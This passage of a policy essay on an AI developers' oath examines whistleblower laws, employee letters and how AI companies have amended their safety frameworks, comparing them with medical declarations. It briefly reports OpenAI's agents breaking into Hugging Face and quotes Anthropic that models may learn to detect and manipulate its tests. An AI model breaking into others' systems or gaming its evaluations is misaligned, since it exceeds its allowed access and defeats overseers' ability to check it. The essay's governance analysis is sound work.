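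It is also still only a bill. Legisletter's tracking page, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, records nothing after 15 May 2025, when Grassley introduced it and the Senate referred it to committee. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass. Congress was still deciding what to put in that bill on 3 December, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls*. Passage looks less likely in the House. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that none of the eleven had reached a full House vote by mid-September. Congress could also leave staff worse off. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a proposal to override state AI laws for three years.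 Whether it would affect SB 53's protection for staff would depend on the final wording.

The European Union protects the widest range of people. Article 87 of its AI Act applies the Whistleblower Directive of 2019 to anyone who reports a breach of the act. The act requires companies with the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents, so many safety failures would be breaches. Staff can go to the authorities without telling their employer first, and the European Commission's AI Office has run an anonymous reporting tool since November 2025. A worker may go public if the authorities do not act in time, usually within three months, or if the public faces imminent danger. She is also not liable for breaking a confidentiality agreement if she reasonably believed she had to do so to reveal the breach.

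These rules would help a researcher in Paris or Dublin. But most frontier developers work in the United States, and an engineer fired from a job in San Francisco probably can't use a European law to get it back.

### Refusing an order

All three sets of rules mainly cover people who pass on information. An oath would often require other actions, such as refusing to release a model. SB 53's own staff provisions and the federal bill have no clause on refusal.

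California's labour code forbids employers to punish someone for refusing to take part in a violation of the law. SB 53, a later act, made this protection more useful to AI staff by requiring the largest developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. If an executive ordered a release before the company had finished the tests its framework requires, the release would probably be illegal, and an engineer who refused to help could claim protection. If the company had only announced the tests at a conference, the engineer's claim would be much weaker.

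Drafters could use this by having developers swear not to help break their company's published safety framework. The promise would be weaker than many campaigners want, and the company could still change the framework if it published its reasons. But a junior employee who kept the promise would have partial legal protection. An engineer who refuses lawful work because she considers it "against humanity" has almost nothing to rely on except her colleagues and the company's fear of bad publicity.

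### Open letters, a joint statement and resignations

AI staff have already taken public stands without an oath. In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that companies had strong financial reasons to avoid oversight and that confidentiality agreements stopped staff from voicing concerns. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reports that they asked companies not to retaliate against people who made information about risks public after other processes had failed. They also wanted an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.

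Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* complained that the signatories gave few details about the recklessness they alleged. The complaint is fair, but people who believe their contracts forbid them to give details cannot easily answer it. All the signatories still working at OpenAI withheld their names. SB 53 has since given some staff the anonymous internal channel and a route to the authorities. Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill protects disclosures to an outside expert body or to the public, the two kinds that would have mattered most in the METR dispute.

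Two years later, signing had become much safer for employees because their bosses were signing too. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to pace automated AI development deliberately. The signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki and Mark Chen, who lead OpenAI's research.

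However, the statement only asks a government to make slowing down possible. Signatories don't promise to slow down themselves, so they could speed up automated AI research without contradicting it. According to the statement, each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, which is why signatories might not slow down. Leo Gao, a signatory at OpenAI, commented that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

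A personal pledge would be harder for an employee to keep than a joint statement, and the test would probably come at a worse time. She would have to keep it without her fellow signers beside her, perhaps years later, in a meeting with a manager who wants the work finished. But she could act on it without waiting for the US government, and her colleagues could tell whether she had kept it. Joint statements are better for problems that no company can solve by itself, such as a race between companies, while a pledge suits conduct that one person controls, such as signing a false test report or hiding a break-in.

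The large number of signatures still helps the case for an oath, because it shows that AI staff can organise across rival companies. An oath could use similar numbers to protect the people who take it. For example, they might all promise to ask publicly for written reasons whenever a company dismisses one of them for keeping the oath. OpenAI found it easy to dismiss three people, but it might have hesitated if several hundred colleagues had already made that promise.

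Other employees have left. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who together had led OpenAI's work on controlling future superhuman AI, left in 2024, according to VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety*. In September 2026, a researcher who had just left Anthropic said that the people building AI "earnestly believe it could kill us all", and a senior colleague publicly agreed (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, 2026, *‘Gambling with our lives’*).

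Resigning shows that somebody is serious, because they give up money and influence. They don't necessarily leave the industry. Leike moved to Anthropic, and his name is on *Pacing the Frontier*. But, as with the Never Again pledge, if an oath ends in resignation, the company loses its most conscientious staff. The colleague who agreed in public is at least as interesting a model, since a company that tolerates such remarks gets the warning and keeps the person who gave it.

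### A doctor's position

A hospital can dismiss a doctor, but it can't take away her licence or release her from her duties to patients, which come from outside the hospital. In Britain, for example, the General Medical Council's guidance on patient safety requires doctors to raise concerns and forbids them to sign any contract that would stop them. A doctor offered a gagging clause can say that her regulator won't let her accept it. When OpenAI asked Kokotajlo to promise silence, he had no regulator to cite and had to risk his own money to refuse. AI engineers could give the doctor's answer only if they had something like the licence Sharma proposes.

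Lawmakers are still strengthening doctors' independence, sometimes because of AI. On 30 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed a measure to ensure that doctors can use their own professional judgement when AI or other tools play a part in a patient's care (Governor of California, *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger*, 2026). A doctor there can therefore reject a diagnostic program's advice on professional grounds, but the engineers who build such a program have no comparable right to reject a manager's instructions about it.

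Doctors suffer retaliation despite their protections. Raj Mattu, a cardiologist in Coventry, had a licence, a professional duty to speak and a whistleblower law to protect him when he warned in 2001 that overcrowding at his hospital was endangering patients. His employer suspended him the following year and dismissed him in 2010. An employment tribunal ruled in 2014 that the dismissal was unfair.

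A medical licence helps a doctor most after she loses a post for refusing or reporting, because she can apply to any hospital that needs her specialty and will owe its patients the same duties. A safety researcher dismissed for the same reason can apply to only a handful of frontier companies, and her next employer will decide for itself what she may see and whom she may tell.

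## How AI companies have amended their own safety commitments

No AI developers' oath is old enough to have an amendment record like the Declaration of Geneva's. The closest equivalent is the set of promises AI companies have published about their own conduct since 2018. The companies have revised these often, making some stricter but dropping or weakening the most important promises of restraint.

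### Google's pledges on weapons and surveillance

In June 2018 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published a set of AI principles after thousands of employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage. The principles listed four kinds of AI that Google would not design or deploy: AI likely to cause overall harm, weapons whose main purpose is to injure people, surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms", and AI whose purpose went against international law and human rights. Pichai added that Google would keep working with the armed forces in other areas, and that the list "may evolve".

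On 4 February 2025 Google deleted the whole list. Demis Hassabis, head of its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, explained the new principles in a blog post the same day. They wrote that there was a global competition for leadership in AI, that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together on AI that supports national security. In the new principles Google promises human oversight to keep AI in line with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights", but names nothing that it will refuse to build.

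As with the doctors' pledge, we can ask whether somebody could keep one version of the principles and break the other. Google clearly could, because building a lawful targeting system for an allied army would break its 2018 principles but might be allowed under those of 2025. Even if democracies need such weapons, as a reasonable person might decide, Google could have narrowed the ban, for example to weapons that choose their own targets. Competition between countries is also a much weaker reason for dropping the pledge on surveillance than for dropping the one on weapons.

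### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy defined levels of dangerous capability and the protections each level required. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the protections in place before reaching the next level.

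Anthropic has since revised the policy eight times. The latest version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on 8 July 2026 and logs the changes, with reasons for most of them. In October 2024 the company extended the longest interval between full evaluations from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led teams to test often rather than thoroughly. It also downgraded the threshold for models that can copy themselves and survive without human help to a checkpoint that triggers more testing, and added a threshold for models that can greatly speed up AI research.

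On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed one of its security standards, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee trying to steal a model. It argued that few employees could do this, and that the main danger at this level came from users who get around a model's safeguards. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied the standard. The argument may be right, but the timing of the change invites suspicion.

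The biggest change came on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic split the policy into plans it expects to carry out whatever its competitors do and recommendations for the whole industry that it "cannot commit to following" alone. It still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It also promises a delay if it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can show they have contained the risk of catastrophe, and its own protections are weaker than theirs. "Highly capable" means roughly that the model could replace all of Anthropic's researchers or double the pace of AI progress. The company admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either condition is met, which makes it hard for anyone else to hold it to the promise.

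Anthropic widened its exception for competitors over the years. In 2023 it said it might loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards catastrophe. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) included a footnote allowing the company to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent protections. In 2026 Anthropic based its main promise on competitors' behaviour.

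The same revision made Anthropic more open. It must now publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and an outside expert must review the report if it covers a highly capable model and the public version omits important information. The company also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments". According to Anthropic's own assessment in *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met one goal, an automated method of finding ways round its safeguards, almost three months early.

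The four revisions since then have been smaller, with some changes strengthening the company's commitments and others weakening them. In April 2026 the company gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that chooses some of its directors, the power to demand outside reviews and approve the reviewers. In July it stopped promising to show completely unredacted risk reports to all staff with regular clearance and instead promised to show them to at least 200 employees, because some of the information is highly sensitive and the company is growing. But it must also disclose when it removes something from the public version.

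### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. Under the framework, OpenAI would score each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical in several areas. It would release a model only if the risk was medium or lower once safeguards were in place, and would stop developing a model if the risk remained critical.

On 15 April 2025, OpenAI replaced its 2023 Preparedness Framework with *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025), under which it assesses whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm from a model with High or Critical capability. The 2023 version also judged risk after safeguards, so a very capable model could be released under either version. OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion under the framework and now handles it through its usage rules and other policies. The blogger thezvi, in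 *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that the new version covers only dangers that somebody has already named and can measure.

The provision about competitors was more important. It lets OpenAI lower its own requirements if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability and no comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, announce the change publicly, and judge that it will not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Its safeguards must also remain stronger than the competitor's. Fortune (2025) pointed out that OpenAI could now release a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one, and reported that experts disagreed about the changes. OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met the conditions, though they are stricter than an unconditional right to copy competitors. Two companies with the same clause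 could also lower their safeguards in turn, each remaining slightly more careful than the other had been.

OpenAI became stricter in 2026. In August, it announced that it was rewriting its safety framework after its agents had broken into Hugging Face and its own tests had suggested that its Astra model might reach the Critical level for hacking. It had paused one kind of training for two weeks and was keeping its largest planned run of this kind on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of its new monitoring at about 20%. OpenAI denied that it was only reacting to the break-in.

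The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt development of a model with Critical capability until it had specified suitable safeguards, so the written promise may well have influenced these decisions. But OpenAI also wrote the standard that let the work resume. On 1 September, still using the April 2025 framework, OpenAI rated Astra Critical in *Path to Astra* and set out stronger safeguards for releasing it.

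The record of amendments doesn't show whether a company was following its commitments before it changed them. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a New York Times report, based on company emails, that OpenAI had ignored staff warnings about security months before the Hugging Face break-in. Executives had pressed for faster testing, which went ahead without adequate security checks.

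### The main amendments compared

The table leaves out minor edits. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated safety officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust.

| Promise and date of change | Before | After | Who decided | Notice | Stated reason | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, February 2025 | No weapons meant to injure people, and no surveillance that violates international norms | Human oversight in line with international law and human rights | Management | Same day | Global competition, which democracies should lead | Looser |
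| Anthropic, October 2024 | Full evaluations at least every three months | At least every six months, with a new threshold for AI research | Board | Same day | Frequent testing crowded out better testing | Mixed |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Security standard excludes only the most sophisticated insiders working for a state | It excludes all sophisticated insiders | Board | Entry in the change log | Models at this level don't need the protection | Looser |
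| Anthropic, February 2026 | Pause if protections are inadequate | Promised delays depend on competitors, and regular risk reports begin | Board | Same day | A company that pauses alone could make the world less safe | Looser on pausing, tighter on reporting |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Trust has no formal power over outside reviews | Trust can demand a review and must approve reviewers | Board | Entry in the change log | None in the log | Tighter |
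| Anthropic, July 2026 | All staff with regular clearance see unredacted risk reports | At least 200 employees see them, and the public learns of redactions | Board | Entry in the change log | Sensitive information in a growing company | Mixed |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | No release above medium risk after safeguards | Release with sufficient safeguards, which may be lower if a competitor's are | Management, advised by a staff safety group | Same day | A competitor's release may already have raised the risk | Looser |
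| OpenAI, August 2026 | The framework of April 2025 | Stronger monitoring and security, with a rewrite in progress | Management | Announced before the new text | Models are reaching the critical thresholds | Tighter |

OpenAI announced the rewrite in August 2026, before it had settled the new text, so outsiders had a chance to comment. In the cases marked "same day", outsiders learned of the change after the company had decided on it.

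### The White House commitments of 2023

Companies have also made promises jointly, which should make each less afraid of falling behind the others. In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight voluntary commitments at the White House, including letting outsiders test their models, sharing information about risks, and protecting the weights, the files that contain a trained model. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies said they would keep the commitments until regulation covering the same subjects came into force. Congress has not passed such a law, so the commitments still apply under their own terms.

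*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Jennifer Wang and three colleagues, scored the sixteen companies on whether they had kept their commitments, based on what each had made public. The average score was 52%, and OpenAI had the highest, 83%. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero.

These figures measure disclosure as much as conduct. A company with excellent security would have scored zero if it disclosed nothing about it, and companies have sensible reasons not to describe their defences in public. But if a company publishes no evidence that it has kept a promise, outsiders cannot tell whether it has. Wang and her colleagues conclude that companies should disclose how they meet their commitments in a form that others can verify.

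### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", also known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Alphabet (Google's parent), Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI. According to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development*, the text makes each company responsible for developing its own technology safely.

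The accord has four points. Each company will monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and use, and make sure that they don't break into other people's systems. It will give an internal team the authority to check that these controls work, bring in independent evaluators, and have an independent board committee review the results. The first point addresses what OpenAI's agents had done that summer.

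Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the agreement's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but nobody announced any means of enforcing it. When asked about misuse, he said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA could deal with bad actors. Duball notes that Trump did not mention the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that deceive the public about their practices.

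The administration and the companies have since made the accord more precise, with deadlines that the White House's AI task force announced in early December. According to LaCasse in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, the companies are to have internal safety teams and arrangements with outside evaluators by 31 December 2026, and internal controls and independent review committees by 31 January 2027. LaCasse calls the deadlines binding but says nobody knows what will happen to a company that misses one.

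Even so, the deadlines make the promise easier to check. In September a company could have said indefinitely that it was working on an internal team, but in January anyone can ask whether the team exists. It will be harder to find out whether the team has any power. A company could meet the deadline by renaming a department, and the public may not learn whether the independent committee has ever objected to anything.

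It is too early to tell whether the signatories are complying with the accord. They did not present it as final. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called it "a start", and Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* reports that it leaves room for federal legislation, although Trump opposes new legislation. It is unclear who could amend the accord or how a company could leave it.

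### The Dumfries House Principles

In September 2026, King Charles invited AI leaders to Dumfries House in Scotland to consider whether they could agree on a set of principles. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts policy discussions, then ran confidential talks and published the newest joint text, a set of ten principles, at Buckingham Palace on 4 December. Under the principles, as quoted in ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026), AI must be "safe, honest and transparent by design", and people must always remain in control of it because the "stakes are ultimate". The principles also include prudence at the frontier and a fair sharing of AI's benefits and burdens.

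It is uncertain whether the companies have promised to follow the Dumfries House Principles. LaCasse, relying on the BBC, describes Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft as signatories. Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) says only that participants from these and other companies contributed to the principles, and that the aim is not to prescribe a system of regulation. A company that contributed to the principles has not thereby promised to follow them. George Osborne, a head of department at OpenAI, said the company welcomed the principles, which is also weaker than adopting them.

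The principles go further than the companies' own policies in stating without exception that people must remain in control. Anthropic's scaling policy says the company "cannot make guarantees" about misaligned systems, because models may learn to detect and manipulate its tests. Companies can endorse an absolute principle more easily when it has no procedure for checking whether they have kept it. John Lazar, the president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, welcomed the text but said engineers now had to put it into practice, including by making clear who is accountable at each stage of a system's life.

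### The companies' defence

Anthropic has defended its amendments at greater length than the other companies. It argues, among other things, that many early promises were unworkable, and its change log supports this. The company found that tests it had specified in advance went out of date, and that lists of controls for future models were too rigid. It has revised its definition of automated AI research twice since February 2026 and admits that this threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", a problem that also arises in writing specific clauses for an oath.

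Anthropic also argues that keeping a promise to pause can do harm if other companies continue. The least careful developers would then set the pace, and the careful company would lose its chance to do safety research on the most capable models. This is a serious argument, but Anthropic would lose money by pausing, and it is judging its own importance to the world's safety. It gave up the general promise to pause in preparation for a situation that it concedes "has not yet arisen".

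Anthropic's chief executive makes an argument that is in some tension with this one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which one company's good practices spread to the others. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then almost always become more interested in that practice. The evidence is his own recollection, but if he is right, a promise that only one company keeps can change what its competitors do, which would have given Anthropic more reason to keep its promise to pause.

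### The critics' reply

Critics answer that competition determines which promises companies keep. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, said after the White House accord that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the "race dynamics" would reduce the risks. There is considerable evidence for this view. Google cited global competition when it dropped its ban on weapons, OpenAI allowed itself to respond to a competitor's release, and Anthropic made its promised delays depend on what competitors do.

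But security failures, worrying test results and the prospect of legislation evidently counter the pressure of competition. OpenAI accepted expensive monitoring and delayed training in August 2026, and Anthropic gave its trust new powers in April. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that in late November the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. Anthropic has also let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like that of employees.

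The companies have mostly strengthened their promises to monitor, report and accept review, while weakening their promises to hold back. Yet both OpenAI and Anthropic did hold back in 2026. In February, Anthropic said it could not commit to its strictest safety recommendations alone. Nine months later, without waiting for its competitors, it stopped releasing new advanced models. This counts in Anthropic's favour and weakens the claim that a company can't afford to act alone. But a company that pauses without having promised to can resume whenever it likes without breaking its word.

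### Comparison with the World Medical Association

The WMA has changed its pledge six times in 69 years, while Anthropic changed its policy eight times in less than three. Some of this difference is reasonable, because a doctor's duties change slowly, a list of dangerous AI capabilities can go out of date within months, and many of Anthropic's changes were small corrections. The speed becomes a problem when outsiders have no time to object. In 2017 the WMA put its draft online for three weeks before the vote, but Anthropic's rules allow it to publish a new version on the day it takes effect.

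National medical associations vote on amendments to the doctors' pledge, although the WMA's Council made two disputed changes without their vote, whereas executives and directors decide on changes at the AI companies. Anthropic's trust is the closest to an outside voter, but the board only has to consult it about changes to the policy. Neither the companies' employees nor the people their models could harm have a vote. Patients have no vote at the WMA either, so medicine offers no model for including the people who could be harmed.

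The greatest difference is that an AI company can release itself from its own promises. A doctor who finds the promise of secrecy inconvenient can break it, but to change it she would have to persuade her national association, which would have to persuade others, and this would take years. The profession as a whole can still loosen its promises, as it did when it made the clause on human life vaguer, but the WMA doesn't treat patients and gains no market share from a weaker pledge. An AI company makes the promise, has to keep it and decides whether to change it, so it can weaken the promise just when keeping it becomes a burden.

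California has restricted this freedom slightly. SB 53 lets the state fine the largest developers up to a million dollars for breaking the safety frameworks they must publish. Companies can still change their frameworks without permission, but they must publish and justify any significant change within 30 days. The law may not cover their most ambitious promises. OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework for its legal duties in May, and says that its Preparedness Framework also includes practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic likewise uses separate documents where the law requires something that its scaling policy doesn't cover.

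When an oath refers to an employer's rules, amending those rules can change what the oath requires. If an Anthropic engineer had sworn in 2025 not to help break the company's scaling policy, her oath would have forbidden her to keep training a dangerous model without adequate protections. The board's decision on 24 February 2026 would have removed much of that duty without her agreement, even though the wording of her oath had not changed.

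## Setting amendment rules and predicting how the oath would change

An AI developers' oath needs its own amendment rules so that an employer's board cannot change what the oath requires. Whoever writes those rules has to judge how soon the text will need changing and in which direction people will try to change it.

### How often professional pledges change

*The Revised Declaration of Geneva* gives the date of every change to the doctors' pledge. The gaps between versions are 20, 15, 11, 11, 1 and 11 years, with a mean of 11.5. Without the Council's 2005 and 2006 edits, which the WMA's members did not vote on, the gaps are 20, 15, 11 and 23 years, with a mean of 17.25. The WMA's ten-year review cycle explains part of the latest gap.

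Ten years is a long time in AI. OpenAI published its first scale of dangerous capabilities in December 2023 and gave its Astra model the top rating, Critical, on 1 September 2026, about 33 months later. An oath adopted on the day the scale was published would not reach its first ten-year review until December 2033. The rating is one company's judgement of its own model, on a scale it rewrote during that period, but no plausible correction for this would extend 33 months to ten years.

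Two other professional texts add a little to the sample. The Declaration of Helsinki, the WMA's rules for medical research, dates from 1964. The World Medical Association's *WMA Declaration of Helsinki* lists ten changes since then, two of which only added explanatory notes. The ACM, the computing society whose code McNamara and colleagues tested on software engineers, keeps a public archive of its 1966 guidelines and its 1972, 1992 and 2018 codes.

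| Text | Years of versions | Gaps in years | Mean gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration of Geneva, all changes | 1948, 1968, 1983, 1994, 2005, 2006, 2017 | 20, 15, 11, 11, 1, 11 | 11.5 |
| Declaration of Geneva, members' votes only | 1948, 1968, 1983, 1994, 2017 | 20, 15, 11, 23 | 17.25 |
| Declaration of Helsinki, all changes | 1964, 1975, 1983, 1989, 1996, 2000, 2002, 2004, 2008, 2013, 2024 | 11, 8, 6, 7, 4, 2, 2, 4, 5, 11 | 6 |
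| Declaration of Helsinki, without the two notes | 1964, 1975, 1983, 1989, 1996, 2000, 2008, 2013, 2024 | 11, 8, 6, 7, 4, 8, 5, 11 | 7.5 |
| ACM guidelines and codes | 1966, 1972, 1992, 2018 | 6, 20, 26 | 17.3 |

The WMA has changed the Declaration of Helsinki about twice as often as the Declaration of Geneva. The Helsinki text is also much longer and more specific. It has grown from 11 paragraphs to 37, and each added rule can become outdated or disputed.

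The ACM, by contrast, replaced rules about particular technologies, which might become outdated, with broad principles in 1992, as Communications of the ACM's *Making a Positive Impact* explains. It then left the text unchanged for 26 years, during which the web and the smartphone arrived. Its ethics committee eventually conceded that the code had "not completely kept pace". A long gap between revisions may therefore mean only that a text is too general to be plainly wrong, so the averages of 17 years don't prove that the texts were still working well.

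### The Declaration of Helsinki and the American drug regulator

A pledge can also lose the support of people who rely on it when it is amended. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) used to require researchers running drug trials abroad, outside its own permission system, to follow the 1989 version of the Declaration of Helsinki or local law, whichever protected people more. It printed the 1989 text in its regulations.

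The WMA then kept amending the Declaration of Helsinki. The 2000 version required researchers to test a new treatment against the best existing one, and allowed a placebo (a dummy treatment) only where no proven treatment existed. It also said that everyone in a study should have access afterwards to the best treatment the study had identified. The United States objected to both provisions. The WMA added notes in 2002 and 2004 that allowed for exceptions, but the FDA still did not adopt the newer text.

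In April 2008 the FDA's *Human Subject Protection; Foreign Clinical Studies* (2008) replaced the declaration with "good clinical practice", a standard that includes informed consent and review by an independent ethics committee. The agency argued that this standard gave better assurance of reliable data, and that the declaration's paragraph on placebos conflicted with American law on trial design. It also objected that the WMA could change the declaration without the FDA's agreement, a concern that would apply to any oath. The agency said that each revision made the old text in the regulations more confusing, and that rewriting the regulations every time would be burdensome, and impossible if a new version contradicted American law.

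The FDA received 32 comments, and several commenters objected to the change. One thought a 40-year-old declaration was unlikely to contradict American ethics rules, which is hard to believe because the government was already disputing two of its paragraphs. Others more sensibly suggested requiring both standards, since the declaration covered conflicts of interest and the duty to publish results. The FDA replied that other rules covered these. Health advocates still thought the change weakened ethical protection, according to *FDA amended rule on non-IND foreign trials criticized* (2008).

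The rule took effect on 27 October 2008, nine days after the WMA had adopted another version. FDA Law Blog's *Fighting Back Against “The Constant Gardener” Perception* notes that the rule covers only a minority of studies. A later FDA information sheet still cited the 1983 declaration for medical devices, so American law had kept two obsolete versions at once.

A government that wrote an AI oath into a licence would face the same choice between fixing one version in law and letting outsiders change the law by amending the oath. If the version were fixed, nobody could loosen the legal text overnight to keep up with a competitor, but the text would soon be obsolete. It is probably better for the law to set its own technical rules and leave the oath as a moral text. That is roughly what happened to the Declaration of Helsinki, which the international guideline on good clinical practice still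 cites as the source of its ethical principles.

### Who votes, and by what majority

The bylaws of the World Medical Association (2023) require three quarters of the votes cast at the General Assembly to change a WMA text on medical ethics. Each national association has one vote for every 10,000 doctors, or part of 10,000, for whom it pays dues. A meeting is valid if a fifth of the members attend and hold a fifth of the possible votes. In theory, associations with 15% of the possible votes could therefore rewrite the pledge, and a smaller share would be enough if some abstained. The Council decides which proposals concern medical ethics and so need the three-quarters majority.

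An AI developers' oath could keep the three-quarters majority but should have a higher quorum, perhaps half of all oath-takers. Oath-takers should vote as individuals, because an oath is a personal promise. A few companies employ most of the likely oath-takers, so the staff of the largest could push through an amendment that suits their employer. To guard against this, the rules could also require a majority among the oath-takers at each of at least three companies.

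Ballots should be secret. WMA delegates normally vote by raising cards, and they hold a secret ballot on policy only if a majority votes for one. Open voting may work for associations that don't employ one another, but an engineer should not have to vote in front of her managers on a promise to disobey them.

The people whom AI might harm are harder to include in the amendment process. The 2024 version of the Declaration of Helsinki calls for "meaningful engagement" with participants in medical studies and their communities, but these participants and communities have no vote on the declaration itself. An AI oath could let a panel of outsiders send an amendment back once, with published reasons. A permanent veto would be hard to justify, because the panel could not claim to represent humanity any more than the developers could.

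### Fixed reviews and reviews after an incident

The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) has recently given up a fixed timetable for reviewing its code because of AI. It used to review the code every five years, as its *Call for Comments* (2026) explains. A month later, in its summary of proposed changes, AAPOR (2026) told members that it would instead do so on a "more frequent and responsive basis". Britain's Institution of Civil Engineers (ICE) overhauled its code in the same month, and ICE (2026) lists the rise of AI among the challenges behind the new rules.

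Five years is certainly too long for rules about AI. But "responsive" reviews have no set date, so a busy or divided committee could put them off indefinitely. The lack of a scheduled review probably also delayed the doctors' promise to respect patients' autonomy.

The best arrangement is probably a fixed review every two years, with extra reviews after certain events. The WMA's bylaws let a fifth of its member associations demand a special assembly, and an AI oath could similarly let a fifth of oath-takers demand a review. The rules could also require a review when an oath-taker's AI system harms outsiders, or when a company rates a model at the top of its own danger scale. These events should start a discussion without forcing a change.

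Careful revision takes time. *The Declaration of Helsinki Revision Process 2024* (Resneck, 2024) describes how the WMA spent 30 months on its latest revision of the Declaration of Helsinki. Representatives of 19 countries worked with outside ethicists, held meetings in eight cities, including Tel Aviv and Washington, and asked for public comments twice. *Informed Consent, Inclusion Prioritized in Revised Ethics for Human Trials* (Firth) reports that the revision passed unanimously. This process works well for principles that should last for decades. But if the WMA had started such a process when OpenAI published its first danger scale, it would have finished only about three months before OpenAI rated a model Critical.

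### A stable pledge with faster technical standards

The WMA partly avoids this problem by dealing with new technology in separate documents. It has not changed the pledge since 2017, but its *Activity Report to the 232nd WMA Council Session* (2026) records that it adopted a statement on AI in medical care in October 2025. It has also been revising the Declaration of Taipei, its rules on health databases, since April 2025, partly because of AI. The last planned expert meeting was in September 2026, so even this faster process is slow by the standards of AI companies.

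The AI developers' oath could contain the promises to refuse, to report and to protect outsiders. A separate standard could list the minimum safety tests, and a committee independent of the companies could update the standard every six months. Drafters would then need to stop these updates from weakening the oath unnoticed.

An AI developers' oath could borrow from the FDA's old rule, under which the more protective of two standards applied. An engineer could promise to follow either the standard in force when she swore or the current one, whichever protects outsiders more. A committee could then add tests for everyone, but if it removed a test, people who had already promised to complete it would still have to.

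This works only if people can tell which standard is more protective, and the dispute over placebos shows that they may disagree. The WMA wanted to protect people in trials from going without a proven treatment, whereas the FDA wanted trials that gave clear answers about whether a drug was safe. AI testing has similar conflicts. For example, giving a model internet access during a test may reveal dangers that a closed test would miss, but it also lets the model attack real websites. The oath would need an independent person or panel to settle such cases.

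### Clauses that are harder to amend

The operating policies of the World Medical Association (2024) still let the Council make editorial changes that don't alter the substance on its own. The Council reports these changes to the next General Assembly for information, so members learn about them only after they have taken effect.

An AI oath needs a clearer test than "substance". Drafters could ask, as with the doctors' pledge, whether somebody could keep the new version while breaking the old one. If so, the amendment weakens the oath, and oath-takers should have to approve it by a three-quarters majority in two votes at least six months apart. One vote with the same majority would be enough for an amendment that only adds duties, and staff could correct typing errors themselves. The Council's deletion of "from its beginning" in 2005 would have passed this test, so the rules should also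 require a vote before anyone removes words that oath-takers adopted to settle a dispute.

The strongest objection to entrenching clauses is that drafters make mistakes, such as Weaver's promise to understand every output. Requiring two votes would delay the repair by six months, which seems tolerable. The delay would also prevent a company's staff from loosening a promise the week a competitor releases a better model. Adding a duty would need only one vote, so later oath-takers could easily repair an omission.

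The promises to refuse even under threat and to report harm deserve this protection most, but lists of tests do not deserve it because they will need frequent correction.

### Comparing old and new wording

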